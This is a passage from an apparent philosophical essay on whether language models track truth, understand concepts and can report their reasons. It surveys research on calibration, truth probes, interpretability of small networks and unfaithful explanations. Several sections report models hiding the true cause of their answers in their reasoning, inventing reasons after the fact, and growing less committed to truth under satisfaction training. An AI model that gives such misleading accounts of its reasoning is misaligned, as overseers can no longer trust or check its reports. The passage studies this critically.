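The Bullshit Index also rose, by 0.285. Liang and colleagues concluded that the training had mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because they estimated each belief from the probability of the first word in a multiple-choice answer, which is itself a kind of output. The models were also small, and few developers would train for immediate satisfaction alone. But before the training, the model's claims depended strongly on the information in the table. This is a problem for Hicks and colleagues, because it means that indifference to the truth is a matter of degree that training can change, not something built into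 language models.

### Asking again and asking differently

The shopping experiment gave the model the relevant facts. When a model has to answer unaided, one way to test whether it tracks the truth is to ask the same question repeatedly and in slightly different forms. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and those in each group required the same reasoning but differed in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools.

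The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. By this measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times and makes only one mistake, on the fourth question. It gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96 per cent. But there are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries at the fourth question, and only five of them leave out the mistake, so the model's score for the whole group is one third.

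The stricter measure is closer to a test of safety, which requires that a system could not easily have gone wrong by the same method. Running the same question again, or changing the names in it, gives a nearby case in which the model might have gone wrong. The single-try figure doesn't show whether errors are spread across all groups or concentrated in a few. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61 per cent of groups. The actual average is 86 per cent, so the errors cluster. The best models' right answers therefore look safe in most groups, though not in all.

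Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Right answers to questions that a model sometimes fails are plainly unsafe. Questions that it always fails are harder to interpret. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 models failed the same version of the question, but there were only 11 failures in 324 tries at the other three versions. Whether the right answers to those three were unsafe depends on whether the models used the same method on all four, which is the generality problem again. The method also depends on how much a model reasons. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for whole groups in mathematics and symbol manipulation fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent.

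Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, although safety rules out only false answers. This made little difference overall, since 95 per cent of the failures were wrong answers. More importantly, they kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how reliable models are in everyday use. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and on groups of questions without images the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent. People who tried one question from each group were right 91 per cent of the time, but nobody asked them all four questions four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 per cent.

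In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle in which a crucial detail had been changed. This is a failure of sensitivity, because the answer stayed the same when the facts in the question changed. It is also much like the error one would expect from a system that repeats what people usually say.

A model's answers can be consistent but false, since it can repeat a firmly held misconception however the question is worded. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) assesses truthfulness by how consistent a model's answers are across neighbouring questions, and describes a training method that makes its beliefs less brittle. It also warns that people could misuse this method to reinforce incorrect information. Kelly and colleagues avoid relying on consistency by checking every answer against a known correct one.

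### Confidence and guessing

A system that is sometimes wrong is more useful if it indicates when it is likely to be wrong. It is well calibrated if 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence. In DeVilling's example, a model gives 50 answers with 70 per cent confidence and 35 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If only 25 were right, it would be overconfident by 20 percentage points.

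A model can be well calibrated without tracking the truth. A program that answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and always reports 50 per cent confidence, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. Good calibration also doesn't help a reader who never sees the model's confidence. If all 50 answers in DeVilling's example read "The answer is X", a reader who believes them will be wrong about 15 without any warning.

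Much of the work on calibration in language models goes back to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They then trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on an exam-style test after its initial training, but noticeably less so after further training.

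These results count against Hila's claim that networks have no access to how well founded their information is. But that access may be shallow. A student who knows he is bad at history can predict his marks in history without knowing how he arrived at any particular answer, and a model might likewise have learned that it usually gets questions about obscure people wrong.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that false answers are an expected result of how developers train and score models. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. Kalai's team showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to imitate the text can be expected to get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but most tests discourage that. If a right answer earns one point and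 a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a model that is only 20 per cent sure still gains 0.2 points on average by guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering. It therefore does better to answer only when p is above 75 per cent. The paper's argument explains guessing by how tests are scored, without assuming that models are indifferent to the truth. A student who guesses in an exam without penalties may care a great deal about being right.

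Most wrong answers still come without a warning. Kelly and colleagues used another model to examine failed responses and found that Anthropic's models had expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of theirs, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. They didn't examine correct responses in the same way, so Anthropic's models may be better at recognising their mistakes, or they may hedge more often whether or not they are right.

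### Looking for truth in the activations

A model's answers reflect both the information it has and what its training has led it to say. Researchers have tried to separate these by looking for information about truth in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually use a simple classifier called a probe, trained on the activations for many statements labelled true or false. The probe learns a weight for each number and classifies a statement as true if the weighted sum is high enough. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and true statements should lie further along it than false ones.

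In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to look for such a direction without labels. They turned each question into two statements, one for each answer, and had a probe give them scores p and q between 0 and 1. Since exactly one of the statements is true, the scores should add up to 1 and one of them should be close to 0. They therefore searched for the direction that made this quantity as small as possible:

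(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

Each probe uses a language model's internal activations to score how likely each of two opposite answers to a question is to be true. It is trained to minimize a penalty calculated from the two scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, and two scores of 0.9, which would mean that both answers were probably true, give 1.45. On ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

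Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark worked with simple statements about topics such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. In 2023 they reported that a direction found with one kind of statement often separated true statements from false ones in another kind. By shifting a model's activations along the direction, they could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The second result matters more here because it suggests that the model uses the information, as the Othello network used its representation of the board.

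Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubted that earlier probes had found truth. In tests they published in 2023, probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on the negations of similar statements. A probe might learn, for example, that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and then classify "Paris is not in France" as true. They also found that the method of Burns and colleagues could meet its own conditions and still classify statements badly.

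Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer with better engineering. Truth belongs to exactly one of a statement and its negation, but other properties usually do too, such as being what most people would say or what an encyclopedia would say. A probe that found either of these properties would give the statement and its negation scores that add up to 1, and would be highly accurate on any set of statements about which people are generally right. They did not conclude that models have no beliefs; they thought that representing the truth might well help a system predict text, and that it was an open question whether any model did so.

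Later work raises further doubts about how general these directions are. Waïss Azizian and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained on different tasks found largely unrelated directions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a probe's accuracy on neat, familiar sentences will overstate how well a model separates truth from falsehood in general. However, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) connects whether a model takes back its earlier answers with its internal beliefs. A representation that helps determine when a model takes back an answer is a better candidate for belief than one that only a probe uses.

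### Truth and what people commonly say

Owain Evans, in an essay about GPT-4 and Claude 3, suggests how a model could give truthful answers without evaluating the evidence. Evans thinks that a model answering without writing out any reasoning usually combines many human answers from its training text, giving more weight to those that are relevant to the question and come from the kind of source that led to truthful answers in later training. The combined answer can be more accurate than those of most of the people who contributed to it, as an average of many forecasts often is, but it will usually be wrong where nearly everyone makes the same mistake. Evans calls parts of this account speculative and notes that simple voting can't fully explain how models answer, because they also solve elementary mathematics problems that they have not seen before.

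A language model that represents what people commonly assert, rather than what is true, could still track the truth on many subjects. If the capital of France had been Lyon, people would have written that it was, and the model would have learned to give that answer. Its answers are sensitive to the facts because it learns from human testimony that is sensitive to them. The difference between representing truth and representing common assertion therefore matters only where people's assertions are unreliable, out of date or missing.

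Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, similarly distinguishes inherited from live constraints. A chemist's claim that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead may rest on a calibrated instrument, whose records and later checks could expose an error. A model could print the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. Models inherit the results of corrections people made before training ended, but if a mayor resigns the next day, the model's fixed weights will not change. A model that can search the news or run a program has a live route by which new information can correct its answer. Reynolds predicts that each such route should help mainly with the tasks that need it, so a search engine should improve answers about mayors more than it improves counting.

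Common misconceptions are an obvious place to test the two hypotheses. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Evans later reported in an essay that models became more truthful as developers made them larger and trained them further for accuracy. This doesn't settle what the models represent, because a model that rejects a popular myth may only have learned that careful writers call it a myth.

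Four statements show what a better test would need.

| Statement | True? | Commonly asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | Yes | Yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | No | Yes |
| The first 7,316 odd numbers add up to 53,523,856. | Yes | No |
| The first 7,316 odd numbers add up to 53,523,866. | No | No |

Both hypotheses predict that a model will accept the first statement. The second statement distinguishes truth from popular opinion, but not from expert opinion. The last two are the most useful because probably nobody had written either of them down, so counting how often each had been asserted would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

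A model that can square 7,316 can check a claim about the sum of the first 7,316 odd numbers, but it might do so by a calculation that has nothing to do with how it stores facts about Paris. To show that the model represents truth in general, researchers would have to find a single direction in its activations that separates true from false statements about cities, myths and new sums, including their negations. They could then shift the activations along that direction while the model considers the false claim that the first 7,316 odd numbers add up to 53,523,866. If the model accepted that total and inferred that adding the next odd number gives 53,538,499, the result would be very poorly explained by a direction that represents only how commonly people assert a statement.

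## Whether models work from reasons and can report them

A model that accepts the correct sum of the first 7,316 odd numbers and rejects an incorrect one tracks the truth about that sum. To have insight into it, the model would also have to reach the sum from whatever makes it correct. Nobody can yet trace everything a large model does to answer such a question, but researchers have come close with very small networks that learn a single task.

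### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. They trained the network repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

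The network soon got every training question right but still did badly on unseen questions. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training questions. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The finished network treats each number as an angle. If a full turn is 113 steps, adding 55 and 71 means turning 55 steps and then 71 more, which goes once round the circle and stops at 13. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry:

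cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. The score is highest when c is the right answer. But on a single circle, some wrong answer always scores about 0.998 when the right one scores 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

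Nanda and colleagues checked that the network relied on these circles by removing parts of its calculation. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five circles, and improved when they kept all five and removed everything else.

Nanda and colleagues also followed how the mechanism developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the circles, and by 14,000 it had discarded most of what it had memorised. Its answers to the training questions stayed right throughout the middle period. But the later in that period the researchers removed the five circles, the worse those answers became, so the network was coming to depend on the circles for answers it already had. If 55 + 71 was one of the training questions, the network would have printed 13 both before and after this change, but on different grounds, and asking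 the question again would not have revealed the difference.

The training penalised large weights but did not reward the network for finding a reason. The circles needed smaller weights than a memorised table, and without the penalty or something similar, the network never generalised.

The finished network gets its answers from the structure that makes them right, because numbers modulo 113 combine in the same way as turns through 113ths of a circle. But so did the clerk who multiplied with a table of quarter squares. Someone who understands why 55 + 71 gives 13 on a clock with 113 hours can also work out the answer for a clock with 114. The network can't, because its input has no place for the number of hours, so it can use the structure only to add modulo 113.

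### Good predictions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time. A probe could read the current intersection from the network's activations in 91 per cent of cases.

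Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had a coherent map. If it did, it would give the same onward choices to any two drivers who reached the same corner by different roads and were going to the same place. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on a measure of this, and the shortest-route network scored 0.10. It very often treated the same corner as two different situations, depending on how the driver had got there.

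This matters when something unusual happens. Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the network's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, as if a road were closed. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and to 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent of turns. Another network, trained on random wanderings, still produced a valid route every time with 10 per cent of its turns replaced. It was larger and had much more training data, but these differences can't fully explain its robustness, because a network of the same size trained on 31 million near-shortest routes was as fragile as the first. Random wanderings include turns that a sensible driver wouldn't make, so they contain more information about the streets.

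Testing only whether a network's next step is legal can miss such failures completely. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

Research on planetary orbits bears more directly on whether models work from reasons. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets'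 positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

They then trained it further to predict forces, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When they repeated this with a model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law every time. The original network could therefore predict where a planet would go next without having a general law of force.

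Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure was partly due to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones, and even at the end it had only a rough map of space. With such a poor representation of distance, it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

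Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions a network could use. When a network could use 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well.

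The mathematics of motion helps to explain why. Over a short time Δt, the next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only two positions has too little information to draw the ellipse from past points, so it needs something equivalent to a. The researchers chose this restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, so the network didn't discover by itself that the two latest positions were the ones to use. The network that used ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because it coped better with noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one with less of the explanation.

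The same caution applies to the Othello networks, which earlier seemed to keep track of the whole board. When Vafa and colleagues trained such a network further to print the full board, it often made mistakes. But the mistaken boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones, so the network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves.

However, failing to find a structure doesn't prove that it is absent. Researchers once thought that networks multiply modulo a prime by some tangled method, unlike the circles they use for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the researchers had been using a mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool shows that the method is simple, because the networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is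 5. Networks can also learn different mechanisms for the same additions, depending on their training settings, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has an internal pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers raised this pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. A model has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things into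 facts and can keep those facts up to date, as the Othello network did with its board. It has principled understanding if it finds a compact rule behind many facts. Their main example of this is the network that adds on a circle.

The Manhattan network is hard to place on this scale. A probe can find the driver's location in the network's activations, which suggests state-of-the-world understanding. But the network often fails to treat a corner as the same corner when the driver arrives by another road, and even the lowest level requires connecting different appearances of one thing. A researcher who had used only the probe would have overestimated the network's understanding.

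The ellipse network reduces many planetary positions to the few numbers that describe an ellipse. Principled understanding involves this kind of compression, but ellipses don't explain why planets move as they do. A compact rule gives explanatory understanding only if the facts depend on what the rule describes. The addition network meets this condition because the way numbers combine around the circle makes its answers right.

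Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that the addition circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding. They count its success on unseen sums as evidence of the abilities that Hills and Grimm associate with grasping. This is too generous, because generalising to new sums is an achievement but only a small part of what Hills and Grimm mean by grasping. Hills's list also includes following and giving explanations, and Grimm's "what if" questions would include one about a clock with 114 hours.

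They are more cautious about large models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms running at the same time. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to the words about sport and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. Researchers have also found a circuit that follows the form of an argument in logic problems, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as one concluding that some apples are institutions.

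When such a model accepts a valid argument with sensible premises, its answer may rest on the logic, the plausibility of the conclusion, or both. People have mixed grounds too, like the mathematician who had both a textbook and an explanation for her theorem. The argument about apples tests whether the logic is enough by itself, and a model that rejects it probably also relied on plausibility when it accepted the sensible one.

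### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Teachers often ask students to define a concept, because students who can define it can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the assumption behind this practice. Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept, and let F_h be all the ways in which people actually sort them, including the mistaken ones. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

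f ∈ F_h and f = f* on S together imply f = f* everywhere.

A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have the concept. But language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, so they could answer these questions correctly without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then gave each model tasks that used the concepts it had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

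| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 27 per cent |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the reported rate for the first task so that pure guessing would score 1, which makes the results look worse than they were.

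Mancoridis and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a definition alone is too weak a test, even for people, since a teacher might also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. The researchers therefore simulated stricter tests that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed these did only modestly better on ten further questions. The second objection is that the tasks might be too hard for people as well. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, no person who understood the concept would make. This is weaker evidence than measuring how people perform. For example, one task involved finding psychological biases in posts from an internet forum, and many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy might miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel.

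The definition is also too strict, because a model lacks the concept if f differs from f* on even one input. By that standard, a poet who once miscounted a syllable wouldn't understand what a haiku is. The test should instead be how often the model makes errors and whether it can correct them.

In a separate test, models judged examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Some of the older models' failures may therefore have come from answering without reasoning first, rather than from lacking the concept. All of these models are now out of date, and the rates are little evidence about current ones. But the gap between defining a concept and applying it is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation of the odd-number theorem as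 proof that it can use the explanation.

### How a model added 36 and 59

A model may be unable to report a reason it worked from, or may report a good reason that it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, including those it used to add 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz describe three mechanisms that worked together. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and a third determined that its last two digits were 95.

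The rough estimate and the last digit would be enough to find the sum. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the one nearest to 92 is 95. This method gives the exact sum as long as the estimate is off by no more than 4.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The blog post *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025) quotes this reply and reports the physicist Hossenfelder's view that the model was "free-associating numbers" and lacks self-awareness. The charge of free association is unfair, because the model combined an estimate with an exact last digit, a sensible method that works for a reason. The charge that it lacks self-awareness is stronger, because the model described a method it had not used.

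Yet its reply correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, because six and nine make fifteen, and the extra ten brings the tens to nine. Researchers call an account of how a system reached its answer faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. The model's reply is not faithful in this sense, even though its arithmetic is right. By contrast, a pupil who says "I copied it from Anna" may be giving a faithful account, but it doesn't explain why the answer is right.

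The mismatch isn't very surprising. The model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, which often mention carrying. It developed its mechanisms for adding because they helped it predict the right digits, and nothing in its training text described them. The question was also ambiguous, since a teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants to see a valid method, which the model gave.

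If the model's explanation played no part in producing the answer, the model did not accept 95 because of it, so the answer fails the third condition for insight with respect to that reason. The result might be different if the model wrote out the carrying before it answered. It would then predict the total from text that included those steps, so they could help determine the total. They still might not, just as some of the correct checks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had no effect on the answer.

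### How often explanations leave out the cause

Researchers can measure unfaithfulness by giving a model an improper reason to choose an answer and checking whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible step-by-step arguments for it. This and a similar manipulation lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

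Those models wrote their reasoning only when prompted to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

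These percentages cover only questions where a planted hint influenced the model's answer, so they don't estimate how often models' explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. A hint can also lead a model to a genuine reason. A student who looks at answer (B) again because a professor favours it, and then sees why (B) is right, could reasonably leave the professor out of the explanation. Moving the hint to a wrong answer tests for this. If the model argues just as readily for (C) when the professor favours (C), it did not choose (B) because of its argument for (B).

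Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared what models achieved with how well they explained it. In one task, models chose settings for a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a processor, to make the code run faster. Their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations did. In the other task, they chose settings for training a neural network, and their explanations were 30 points better than their actions.

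The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from them which kind of failure had occurred. However, the combined difference of 61 points comes from only two tasks and has a very wide margin of error, from about 33 to 91. The scoring also somewhat favours this pattern. Chacón Sartori counts an explanation as correct if the mechanism it describes matches the measurements, and chose the compiler task because its measurements reveal little about the mechanism. A true explanation could therefore fail that test because no measurement confirmed it. The results still give a reason to examine a model's explanation and its success separately.

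### Whether models can observe their own states

The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would be easy to understand if models had no access to their own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether they have any. Lindsey recorded the activations that represent a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The advantage over simply asking a model about its thoughts is that the experimenter knows the right answer.

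Models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. The strongest model did so about 20 per cent of the time, according to an overview of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. This rate is low, but a model with no access to its activations would hardly ever name the right concept.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same ability in models with public weights. These models detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one when there was none. The ability came from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, not from the original training on text. Other researchers who repeated the experiment found that models could often tell that something was unusual but not what it was. In those cases, the models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

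Knowing why one accepts a statement takes more than detecting a foreign thought, and another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing it. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Models usually said it was an accident. But if he also added the word's concept to the activations from before the word appeared, they were more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. So their answers depended partly on their earlier internal state, and not just on whether the word fitted the text. The invented reasons show that a model can have access to an internal state and still give a false account of it.

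Work on a different feature of Claude suggests why such access might be partial. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that play a special role in its processing. It compared them to the thoughts that people can describe and deliberately reason with, as opposed to what the brain does automatically. If the comparison is right, a model might be able to report what is in this collection and very little else. It would then have no more access to an estimate of "roughly 92" that never entered the collection than a person has to the workings of memory.

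### What people say about their own reasons

People also give confident explanations of choices whose causes they don't know. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it. In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

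Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using general beliefs about what causes such choices, not by observing the actual cause. Their evidence was that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. The model that described carrying the 1 seems to have done something similar, giving the standard explanation of how a person adds 36 and 59.

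But Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they solve a problem, and that errors arise mainly when they explain themselves afterwards or answer questions about influences they never noticed. For example, a person who has just carried a 1 on paper can correctly say so. The distinction also makes sense for language models, whose written working can be checked in the same way. Nobody has given people and models the same set of tasks, though, so it would be unfair to compare the worst explanations from one with the best from the other.

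### Whether insight requires a faithful report

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a case that involves insight itself. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord, as if by accident, and set it moving. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most did not mention the moving cord when they explained how they had thought of it. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

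The professor may have been wrong about where his idea came from, but he could see that it worked because a swinging cord comes within reach of someone holding the other cord. If he accepted the solution for that reason, he had insight into it. Insight therefore doesn't require an accurate account of how an idea arose. It doesn't require an accurate account of the underlying mechanism either, since mathematicians understand proofs without being able to say what their neurons were doing.

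Insight requires that the reason a person or machine grasps be one that sustains the belief. The model in the hint experiments fails this test if it would have defended any answer that the professor favoured. Its explanation is then unfaithful about what sustains its belief. The psychologist's story about monkeys is also unfaithful, but about something that doesn't matter for insight. A rate of unfaithful explanations can include both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure how often insight is missing.

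Some philosophers would require more. BonJour requires access to one's reasons, which for the odd-number theorem are the L-shaped borders, not the brain processes or activations that represent them. Under Sosa's standard of reflective knowledge, however, mistaken self-reports do count against a model. If insight has to be conscious, even more may be required. According to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's work, one leading theory of consciousness requires a system to evaluate its own states, detect its errors and report them to itself, though not necessarily aloud.

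Even on that theory, a speaker could have insight and explain it badly. Suppose a child is asked for the sum of the first five odd numbers. She builds a square of tiles with four on each side, adds a border of nine, and answers 25. Asked for the sum without the corner tile, she removes it and says 24. If she then insists that she "just counted", her report is wrong, and how she used the tiles is much better evidence of what she has grasped than what she says.

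## Proofs that are certified but not understood

The child with the tiles can take in her whole reason at a glance. Nobody can do that with a proof that fills thousands of pages or needs weeks of computation, and people have disagreed for fifty years about what such a proof gives those who accept it. The disagreement began with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours.

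### The four-colour theorem

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, then restore the country and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if a smallest counterexample can't contain it. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand arrangements and showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that every arrangement on the list was reducible. So there is no smallest counterexample, which means that no map needs five colours.

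In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had made mathematics partly empirical. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through all of it, but nobody had gone through the computer's part of this one. People trusted it because they had evidence that the machine and its program worked, much as they trust a telescope. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

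Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that people can know the theorem a priori, without their justification resting on experience. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory only to preserve the reasons for the earlier steps, and "my memory is reliable" is not one of the premises. Burge thinks testimony can work the same way. People may accept an intelligible message as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and reading the message merely conveys it to them. He extended this to the output of computers.

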